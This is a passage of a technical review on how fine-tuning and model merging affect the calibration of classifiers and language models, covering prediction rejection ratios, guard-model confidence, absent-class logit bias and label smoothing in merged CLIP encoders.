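Suppose a model gives four answers that are wrong, right, wrong and right, in order from least to most confident. If we discard the least confident answer one at a time, the share of right answers among those left goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, an average of 0.67. Discarding both wrong answers first, which is ideal, gives an average of 0.79, and discarding at random gives 0.50. The PRR is therefore about 0.57. Because the PRR depends only on the order of the outputs, it doesn't change when confidence rises uniformly.

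### Better and worse in almost equal numbers

After fine-tuning, PRR was lower in 112 of the 216 combinations and higher in 104. After correction for multiple comparisons, 43 of the decreases and 47 of the increases were statistically significant. Flores and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change cannot be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

The even split is partly an artefact, however. Some of the 12 scores, such as average token probability, rise with confidence. Others rise with doubt, such as entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The totals appear to count every fall in PRR as a deterioration, whether the score rises with confidence or with doubt. For average token probability, PRR rose in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and dataset and fell in 5. For average token entropy, it fell in 13 and rose in 5, with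 nearly the same numbers and opposite signs. Together the two scores add 18 "worse" and 18 "better" results to the totals, even though they carry almost the same information.

Judged by token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking more often than it worsened it. Four of the five falls were on maths, in the four smallest models. The comparison with the untuned models is weak, though, because those models often did not attempt the task, as Flores and colleagues note. They therefore also compared the models after one epoch of fine-tuning with the finished ones. PRR was lower in the finished models in 110 of 216 combinations, and only two changes were significant.

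The changes within a run are more worrying. Flores and colleagues trained for ten epochs and computed PRR after each. The largest drop from one epoch to the next was 0.290. For average token probability, the worst drop in a run ranged from 0.020, for Flan-T5 on maths, to 0.200, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on question answering. Each figure is the worst of several steps, and the translation test had only 253 sentences, so some of the size is due to chance. Still, training for one more epoch can noticeably reorder a team's review queue.

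The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on translation, fine-tuning raised the PRR of token probability by 0.092 on average, but the standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.107, so the same recipe could improve the ranking in one run and harm it in another. For BART on question answering, the rise was 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.006.

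Flores and colleagues also tracked individual outputs, and found that token probabilities tended to rise with more epochs whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama on question answering, 51% of the test outputs had higher confidence and lower quality at the end of fine-tuning than after the first epoch, and only 12% had lower confidence and higher quality. In one example, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. An operator who reviewed only outputs scoring below 0.50 would have reviewed the first answer but not the second, which was wrong.

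They then tested whether the scores could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC of Qwen's token probability fell from 0.687 to 0.553, close to chance. BART's rose from 0.563 to 0.639 between its first and last epochs.

### Class probabilities and stated confidence

Engineers can get a class probability from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts words with a new classification head, as they usually do with BERT and RoBERTa. They can also keep that layer, ask the model to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and apply softmax to the logits of the label words only.

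A user can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Its Brier score on TruthfulQA worsened by 14.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning on biographies of invented authors. The stated number is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. A temperature fitted to the class logits doesn't correct it. The studies below deal with class probabilities, apart from a few tests on open-ended questions.

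### Examples the model already gets right

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a cause of overconfidence that cannot arise in networks trained from scratch. They put each question to the model several times before fine-tuning and sorted the questions into "known" and "unknown" by whether its answers were correct. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The training sets ranged from all unknown to all known, and they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each.

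Across the six sets, accuracy showed no regular trend, but calibration error (ECE) rose as the share of known questions increased. Even one known question for every four unknown ones gave a higher ECE than having no known questions. The same pattern appeared on two other question sets that the model had not trained on.

The training curves show that when the model was trained only on known questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The continued rise in confidence is consistent with the logit growth that makes image classifiers overconfident.

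Training on known questions also made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence was above 85% for both. At step 600 its confidence had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Temperature scaling would do little to fix this, because it mainly changes the scale of the scores and not their ranking.

Wang and colleagues define a question as known if the model answers it correctly, so "known" may largely mean "easy", and their result could reflect how quickly any network finishes learning simple examples, whatever the source of its ability. Either way, if a team moves its classifier to a stronger base model, the same data and training recipe could produce a more overconfident classifier, because the stronger model answers more of the training examples correctly from the start. Wang and colleagues expect the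 problem to grow as models improve.

The obvious remedy, deleting known examples, did not work reliably. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the examples and train on the known ones differently. Their method, CogCalib, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I \cdot \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

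where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is a penalty on overconfidence such as label smoothing, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The switch $I$ is 1 if the model's current loss on the example is below a cut-off, which suggests that it already gets the example right, and 0 otherwise. Because the model keeps learning, the method refits the cut-off during training on a separate labelled set. The switch agreed with the slower sorting of known and unknown questions about 99% of the time on multiple-choice tasks, but only about 84% of the time on open-ended ones.

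On Llama 3, CogCalib cut ECE by an average of 57% across seven tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without losing accuracy. On the multiple-choice tasks, ECE was 65% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and 56% lower than with temperature scaling. Unlike with temperature scaling, a team that has already fine-tuned its classifier would have to train it again to use CogCalib.

### Earlier explanations

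*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared a small convolutional network with a fine-tuned BERT on newsgroup posts in 15 categories. BERT was more accurate, at 87.4% against 83.9%, but its expected calibration error was 9.5% against 4.0%. It also gave high confidence to posts from five categories absent from its training data. Kong and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to the model's size, because a network with so many parameters can easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples.

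One method adds two penalties to the training loss. The first uses artificial examples, each a real example moved slightly towards another, with a label that is 90% the first example's and 10% the second's. This discourages abrupt jumps in confidence between neighbouring cases. The second moves a real example in the direction that most increases the loss, far enough that it no longer resembles real data, and penalises any confident prediction there. Across six text datasets, ordinary fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error between 6.7% and 11.6%. The range was 3.6% to 8.2% with temperature scaling and 3.0% to 4.4% with the two penalties. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

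Kong and colleagues also use an invented example to show why AUROC is a poor guide for anyone with a fixed threshold. Two classifiers both give familiar inputs confidences of 0.90 and 0.95. The first gives unfamiliar inputs 0.80 and 0.85, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both have an AUROC of 1, but only thresholds between 0.85 and 0.90 separate the groups for the first classifier, while any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90 does for the second. If fine-tuning raises the confidence of unfamiliar inputs by 0.05, an operator with a threshold of 0.87 would start accepting one of them from the first classifier and still none from the second.

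He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied what language models lose in fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, they tested RoBERTa on its original task of filling in hidden words. With 15% of the tokens hidden, its ECE ranged from 2.7% to 7.5% across seven text collections, even though it had to choose among its whole vocabulary. With half the tokens hidden, the range rose only to between 4.3% and 10.1%.

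They then fine-tuned the model to recognise when two Quora questions mean the same thing, and tracked its average confidence on held-out Quora pairs, pairs of Twitter messages, and Wikipedia text, for which the task makes no sense. The model was most confident about the Wikipedia text throughout training, and its confidence there reached nearly 100% after three epochs. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the Wikipedia text would still tend to score above the question pairs.

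He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrites features that had helped the model handle unfamiliar text, and they tested ways of preserving them. One is to freeze the original weights and train only small added components. Another is to penalise the distance between the new and old weights. Their own method keeps training the model to predict hidden words alongside the classification task. They report that it gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, with competitive accuracy, on three tasks. Engineers can also try to preserve these features by averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier version, which is a form of model merging.

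He and colleagues' account implies that unfamiliar material should change the original features more than familiar material does, and so damage calibration, but Wang and colleagues found that it improved calibration. Both could be right, because Wang and colleagues tested the model on other science and maths questions, while the most striking failure in He and colleagues' work came from text unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new knowledge made models more likely to invent facts, so a team shouldn't fill its training set with unfamiliar facts just to improve calibration.

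Language models can also be miscalibrated when they are adapted without changing their weights. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of adapting a model, including in-context learning, which puts labelled examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights. When labelled data was scarce, they found miscalibration under every method. Combining the model's predictions over several versions of the prompt or the examples improved calibration, and accuracy was similar or better.

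### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The text is usually a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They computed confidence from the logits of the label words.

On prompts, the guards' average ECEs ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard, and individual results ranged from 4.4% to 68.1%. On responses, the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the two HarmBench classifiers. On one prompt benchmark, WildGuard and two versions of Llama-Guard gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%. A rule that sends predictions with confidence below 0.90 to a person would have sent few of these models' predictions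 for review.

The first Llama-Guard had an ECE of 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. If this calibration error is all overconfidence, the guard must have labelled at least 68% of those requests safe, because overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the error rate. Fine-tuning may not have caused all of this error, since Liu and colleagues did not compare the guards with the language models they came from.

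They also tested prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past a chatbot's safety training. ECE was generally higher for these prompts than for the responses to them. WildGuard had the best F1 score on the rewritten prompts, 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues take this as another sign of unreliable confidence. Most of the miscalibration must be underconfidence, unless the two figures were calculated from different counts. An F1 score of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, so at least 21 points of the ECE must come from correct predictions with confidence that was too low. For an operator, underconfidence would fill the review queue with attacks that the guard had already labelled correctly, while overconfidence would let missed attacks through.

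Liu and colleagues tried three repairs that need no retraining. For temperature scaling, they fitted a temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It estimates the guard's bias towards each label by recording the label probabilities for an empty input, such as a single space, and then divides later probabilities by those values. Batch calibration estimates the same bias from a batch of unlabelled real inputs. The table gives the average ECE in per cent for the first two.

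| Guard model | Prompts: uncorrected | Prompts: temperature | Prompts: contextual | Responses: uncorrected | Responses: temperature | Responses: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
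| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 points. Contextual calibration lowered it on prompts for five of six, by at most 2.9 points, but often made it much worse on responses. Batch calibration raised the average on prompts for all six. None of these methods brought any guard's average below 10%.

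The averages for contextual calibration also combine large changes in opposite directions. On HarmBench's harmful requests, Llama-Guard 2's ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8%, while on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark it rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. The method divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label when the input is a single space, then rescales the results to sum to one. Llama-Guard 2 gives a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe, so a prompt it rates 95% safe becomes 83% likely to be unsafe (0.95/0.989 against 0.05/0.011, rescaled). Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can reverse the label. For this guard it reverses every "safe" verdict with a probability below 98.9%, so it works much like a stricter threshold.

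These guards date from 2023 and 2024. Lan and colleagues found that a newer detector, the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 model, also stayed badly calibrated after temperature scaling.

A guard's calibration also depends on which chatbot's responses it classifies. Liu and colleagues split the responses to the rewritten prompts by the model that wrote them. The first Llama-Guard, which its developers trained on responses from their own Llama models, had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from another model, Solar. Some of these subsets were small, which inflates ECE, but a spread this wide is unlikely to be only noise. An operator who replaces the chatbot but keeps the same guard may therefore need to recheck the guard's threshold.

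## A classifier fine-tuned on only half of its classes

Teams often fine-tune a classifier on the classes they have data for, then use it on all the classes it was originally trained on. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to the classes missing from the fine-tuning data, which the paper calls absent classes.

Their smallest test used Office-Home, which has images of 65 classes of object in four styles, such as clip art and product pictures. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on one style, fine-tuned it on 30 randomly chosen classes in another, and tested it on all 65 classes in the new style. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on half the classes in each of ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes) and ImageNet-S (sketches of 1,000 classes). Finally, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches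 images with text, on half the classes in each of eight datasets from the VTAB collection.

Averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, accuracy on the classes used in fine-tuning rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, while accuracy on the classes left out fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 23.6% to 43.3%, so a team that checked only that figure would have considered the fine-tuning a success.

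### Locating the damage

Tu and colleagues had reported the same loss in 2023 and treated it as forgetting. Mai and colleagues first checked whether the network's features had got worse. They averaged the features of some held-out images of each class, then assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. This nearest-class-mean test bypasses the classification head. Fine-tuning raised the test's accuracy on the absent classes from 32.5% to 50.5% on the two ImageNet collections and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home, so the features had improved even for classes not used in fine-tuning. The test helps diagnose the problem, but the team cannot use it as a fix because it needs labelled images of the absent classes, which the team does not have.

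They then split the head's probability for an absent class $c$ into two factors, where $U$ is the set of absent classes:

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in U} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{z_j}} \times \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j \in U} e^{z_j}}$$

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to one of the absent classes. The second is the probability of class $c$ if the classifier may choose only among the absent classes. Restricting the choice in this way tests the second factor alone. On ImageNet-S, fine-tuning raised accuracy on absent-class images from 29.6% to 55.2% under this restriction, but lowered it from 23.4% to 5.3% without the restriction. The network had become better at telling the absent classes apart, but it assigned most of their images to trained classes.

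### Why the trained classes win

The cause lies in how cross-entropy training adjusts the head. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, worked this out for the constant $b_k$ that the head adds to each class's logit. With a learning rate $\eta$, one training step on an example changes it by

$$\Delta b_k = \begin{cases} \eta\,(1 - p_k) & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class} \\ -\eta\, p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

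An absent class is never the true class during fine-tuning, so every step of plain gradient descent lowers its constant. Other optimisers can change the details, but the gradient still never pushes that constant up.

Zheng and colleagues study unlearning, the deliberate removal of a class from a classifier. They subtracted 15 from this constant for one class in a CIFAR-10 network and left the features unchanged. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the others rose from 95.5% to 96.1%.

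Fine-tuning also changes the weights that multiply the features. Mai and colleagues found that these changes pointed in very different directions for the trained classes but in nearly the same direction for the absent ones. The logits of the absent classes therefore fell together and largely kept their order. The weights of the trained classes also grew larger, but this explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. When they rescaled every class's weights to the same length, accuracy on Office-Home's absent classes rose only from 22.4% to 29.8%.

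### Adding a constant to the absent classes

Since the absent classes' logits are too low as a group, Mai and colleagues add the same constant $\gamma$ to all of them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,\bigl(z_k + \gamma \cdot [k \in U]\bigr)$$

The bracket equals 1 for an absent class and 0 for a trained one. The constant preserves the order of the classes within each group but can change the predicted class.

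The team has to choose $\gamma$ without images of the absent classes, and Mai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The average logit gap method takes each fine-tuning image, subtracts the average logit of the absent classes from that of the wrong trained classes, and averages the difference over all images. Wrong classes in both groups had similar logits before fine-tuning, so this average estimates how far fine-tuning has separated the groups' logits. Pseudo cross-validation treats some of the trained classes as absent, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original network on the rest, and finds the constant that balances accuracy between the two groups. It repeats this three times with different splits.

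The table gives accuracy in per cent. Mai and colleagues chose the "best constant" using the test data, to estimate the most the method could achieve.

| | ImageNet-R and -S: trained | Absent | All | Office-Home: trained | Absent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 | 88.3 | 22.4 | 53.5 |
| With average logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 | 87.7 | 44.9 | 65.0 |
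| With pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
| With best constant | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 82.1 |

Correcting by the average logit gap recovers only part of the lost accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on the trained classes by about a point. Pseudo cross-validation recovers more but can overcorrect. On VTAB it cut accuracy on the trained classes from 86.4% to 47.1%, and overall accuracy fell to 57.4%, below the 62.8% without correction.

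The constant, however large, cannot raise accuracy on the absent classes above what the classifier achieves when it chooses only among them. That limit averages 46.6% in the detailed results for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, but two of the corrected figures in the table, 54.0% and 47.6%, are higher, possibly because the two calculations use different lists of classes. The Office-Home figures stay within the limit and are the safer evidence.

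### A wrong answer that skips review

Mai and colleagues use "calibration" to mean this adjustment between groups of classes. They report accuracies, not ECE, but an invented example shows how the shift can affect review at a confidence threshold of 0.90. Suppose a classifier has four classes, cat, dog, horse and sheep, and a team fine-tunes it on only cats and dogs. Fine-tuning raises the cat and dog logits by 3 and lowers the horse and sheep logits by 1.

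| Photo | Cat | Dog | Horse | Sheep | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, before fine-tuning | 3 | −4 | 4 | 1 | Horse | 0.71 |
| Horse, after fine-tuning | 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Cat | 0.95 |
| Cat, after fine-tuning | 6 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Cat | 0.95 |
| Horse, after adding γ = 4 | 6 | −1 | 7 | 4 | Horse | 0.71 |
| Cat, after adding γ = 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Cat | 0.81 |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier labelled the horse image correctly but still sent it to a reviewer. After fine-tuning, it labels the same image a cat with a confidence of 0.95, so no reviewer checks it.

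Using one temperature for all classes cannot correct this. The horse photo and the cat photo have the same four logits in a different order, so they get the same confidence at every temperature. At a temperature of 2, both score 0.77 and go to review, while at 1 both skip it. No temperature sends only the horse photo to review or changes its label. The team may not notice the problem, because held-out images from the fine-tuning data show only cats and dogs.

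Adding 4 to the logits for horse and sheep restores the right label and returns the horse to the review queue. The cat, now at 0.81, goes there too, so the constant adds some reviews. It aligns the two groups of classes but does not make the scores true probabilities, so the team would still have to fit a temperature on labelled cases from all four classes. Vector scaling, which fits a constant for each class, could align the classes and calibrate the scores at once, but it also needs labelled horses and sheep.

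### Errors that an average hides

Suppose the fine-tuned classifier, without the constant, scores a test set with equal numbers of these horse and cat photos. It labels every photo a cat, so half its predictions are right. A temperature of about 4.55 lowers the confidence on every photo to 0.50, which matches the accuracy and makes the ECE zero, but the labels stay the same.

Classwise ECE can reveal the problem. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines it by comparing, for each class, the probability assigned to that class with the share of cases that belong to it, then averaging the errors over the classes. In the example, the error for "cat" is zero because every photo gets a cat probability of 0.50 and half the photos are cats. The error for "horse" is 0.42 because the horses get a horse probability of only 0.26 and the cats get 0.11. The average over the four classes is 0.19.

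That average can hide errors too. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, one class with an error of 0.42 adds only 0.0004 to the average, so a team should look at the figure for each class. Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which temperature scaling did better than vector scaling on the confidence of the predicted class but worse on a per-class measure.

*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tested seven ways of tuning CLIP on 11 datasets and found that the tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report the same pattern for prompt tuning, which learns a short text prefix for the class names and leaves the network's weights unchanged. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because the tuned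 classes need one below 1 and the new classes need one above 1.

Calibration also differs between classes in two-class problems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for the positive class than for the negative one in clinical classifiers, whatever the number of bins. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts but 0.730 on harmless ones, many of which it wrongly flagged. Of the models compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful texts.

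Measuring calibration separately for each true class, however, mixes calibration with the kind of error a model makes. A detector that gives every text a 0.6 probability of being harmful is calibrated if 60% of them are, but its ECE is 0.4 on the harmful texts and 0.6 on the others. The split still shows an operator which kind of mistake is likely to pass the threshold.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) estimates the harm from ignoring such differences when software predicts the properties of chemical compounds. It tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each compound and sends the compound to a laboratory unless the set contains exactly one label. The study scored 1,000 decisions on the rarer class, giving 1 point for a correct automatic answer, −5 for a wrong one and −0.5 for a laboratory test. Answering every case automatically scored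 −1,496. Conformal prediction with one cut-off for all compounds scored −1,337, because it was overconfident about the rare class and sent the wrong compounds to the laboratory. With a separate cut-off for each class, it scored +220.

### Where a constant is not enough

Adding a constant works only if fine-tuning leaves the absent classes distinguishable from one another. Mai and colleagues found that it did over a wide range of settings with stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method. Adam and other methods that adapt the step size for each weight did noticeably worse with poorly chosen settings, but about as well as gradient descent when the learning rate and weight decay were small enough. The gains also shrank when the fine-tuning set had few classes, or closely related ones such as only dogs.

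The method failed on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras. The fine-tuning images came from a limited period at a new site, such as the first month, and the test images came from later. Accuracy on the absent species fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. It fell from 33.9% to 27.3% even when the classifier chose only among absent species, so adding a constant to their scores could not have recovered all the lost accuracy. Mai and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the images over time, such as those caused by seasons and migration.

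Fine-tuning can similarly reduce accuracy on rare classes even when the training data include them. *LIFT+* (2025) studied datasets with many examples of some classes and few of others. Fine-tuning the whole network improved accuracy on the common classes but severely reduced it on the rare ones, even though the training loss adjusted the logits for class size. The paper attributes this to distorted features for the rare classes, which adding a constant to the logits cannot repair.

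Later work has found both kinds of damage in language models. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of each answer list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, much as accuracy on the absent classes did. Subtracting the average change in those facts' logits restored recall almost completely, but a slower loss specific to each fact remained and grew with further training.

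A fixed correction recovers much less of a language model's general ability. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models before and after further training, and measured how much worse the later model predicted ordinary web text. Adding a fixed constant to the logit of each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens recovered at most 9.8% of the loss. Adding a temperature raised the maximum to 36%, but the figure was about 1% for models trained further on mathematics. The study is exploratory, and some of its fits stopped before converging. In a simulation, Yang damaged a model at random, without shifting any token's logit by a constant, and the same correction recovered 29% of the loss. A partial recovery therefore does not prove that a constant shift in the logits caused the damage.

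## Merging fine-tuned models into one

A team that fine-tunes one pre-trained model for several jobs ends up with several full-sized models to store and run. Merging them leaves only one. It also lets organisations that can't pool their training data combine what their models have learned. But the merged model's confidence scores come from weights that no training run produced, so a threshold set on one of the source models may not suit the merged model.

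### Weight averaging and task arithmetic

Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the weights of the pre-trained model, $\theta_t$ the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, and $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ the task vector. Weight averaging takes the mean of the $T$ fine-tuned models, which is the same as adding the mean task vector to the pre-trained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t$$

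Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, replaces $1/T$ with a number $\lambda$ that the team chooses:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the pre-trained model and only one of eight fine-tuning runs changes it, to 0.58. Averaging sets it to 0.51, and task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$ sets it to 0.524. Both methods remove most of the change that run made to this weight.

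For whole models, the loss depends on whether the task vectors point the same way. The share of task $t$'s update that survives averaging, measured along its own direction, is

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{avg}}\cdot\tau_t}{\|\tau_t\|^2} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\tau_j\cdot\tau_t}{\|\tau_t\|^2}$$

Task vectors for unrelated tasks are roughly at right angles to each other, so the products in the last sum are close to zero and about $1/T$ of each update remains, or an eighth for eight tasks. Vectors for the same task point partly in the same direction, so the sum is positive and much more of each update remains. Merging models fine-tuned for different tasks therefore affects confidence differently from merging models fine-tuned for the same task, even though the formula is the same.

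### Eight image classifiers in one encoder

In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image collections (car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, aerial photographs, scenes and house numbers) and merged the resulting models. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. They froze the text encoder and used its outputs for phrases such as "a photo of a" plus the class name as a fixed classification head for each task, so they fine-tuned and merged only the image encoders. The merged model uses one image encoder for all eight tasks and switches heads according to the task.

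They compared two sets of source models. The first set trained in the ordinary way. The second trained with label smoothing, which replaces the usual target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With $K$ classes and strength $\alpha$, the target becomes

$$q_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha+\alpha/K & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class} \\ \alpha/K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is lowest when the gap between the logits is ln 19, about 2.9, and rises if the gap grows further, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

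Label smoothing barely changed the source models' accuracy on their own tasks, but it made the merged model much less accurate. On the smaller of two CLIP versions, the source models averaged 89.8% with smoothing and 89.9% without it. Merging them by task arithmetic gave a model with 51.0% accuracy with smoothing and 70.4% without it. The pre-trained model scored 47.3% before any fine-tuning, so the merge kept a little over half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning but only about an eleventh of the improvement from fine-tuning with smoothing.

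The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller CLIP version. The methods listed below task arithmetic came later, and most try to stop the task vectors from interfering with each other. The last column shows the effect of DisTaC, which raises the smoothed source models' confidence before the merge.

| Merging method | Ordinary sources | Smoothed sources | Smoothed sources after DisTaC |
|---|---|---|---|
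| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| Consensus | 74.8 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| TSVM | 83.3 | 60.7 | 81.5 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 |
| EMR-Merging | 88.5 | 39.2 | 70.3 |

The two methods that did best with ordinary sources did worst with smoothed ones, ending below the original pre-trained model. Two other training techniques that lower confidence caused similar losses in accuracy. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, reduced the accuracy of task arithmetic to 52.3%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well, reduced it to 55.5%. Yoshida and colleagues used strong settings of both, and milder ones would presumably reduce accuracy less.

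### Why confident sources survive the merge

Because the updates to the weights are small, the merged model's logits change roughly in proportion to them. If the margin is the true class's logit minus the highest rival's, then the merged margin on an input from task $t$ is approximately

$$m_{\text{merged}} \approx m_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(m_t - m_{\text{pre}}) + \text{interference}$$

where $m_{\text{pre}}$ and $m_t$ are the margins of the pre-trained model and of the specialist. The interference comes from the other task vectors, which were trained on something else and move the logits in no useful direction. A positive margin means a correct prediction.

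An invented two-class case illustrates this with $\lambda = 0.3$. The pre-trained model is slightly wrong, with a margin of −0.4. The ordinary specialist learned a margin of 6, and the smoothed one stopped at 2.94. The figures in brackets are the confidence in the predicted class.

| | Ordinary source | Smoothed source |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 6.00 (0.998) | 2.94 (0.95) |
| Merged, without interference | 1.52 (0.82) | 0.60 (0.65) |
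| Merged, with interference of −0.7 | 0.82 (0.69), right | −0.10 (0.52), wrong |

Both specialists classify the case correctly, so accuracy doesn't show the difference between them. The ordinary specialist's margin was far larger than it needed to be, so merging can reduce it and the case will still be classified correctly.

This explanation implies that widely separated features protect a model, rather than high confidence itself. A team could make a smoothed source more confident by multiplying its head's weights by ten, but that would multiply all the logits by ten, before and after the merge, and change no merged prediction. In the CLIP experiment the head was fixed, so any extra confidence had to come from the image encoder, which is the part the merge dilutes. Overconfidence was therefore a sign that training had moved the features further apart.

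Yoshida and colleagues give a different argument, based on the shape of the loss. A calibrating penalty of strength $\mu$, such as label smoothing, shifts each task vector by about

$$\delta = -\mu H^{-1} b$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss at the pre-trained weights and $b$ is the gradient of the penalty. At the minimum of its own loss, a model can take a small shift at almost no cost, because the loss is flat there. A merged model generally isn't at any task's minimum, so the same shift can raise the loss in direct proportion to its size. The proof assumes small updates and a well-behaved loss, and the sign of the effect depends on the directions involved. It therefore establishes that smoothing can harm a merge, but the size of the harm has to come from the experiments.

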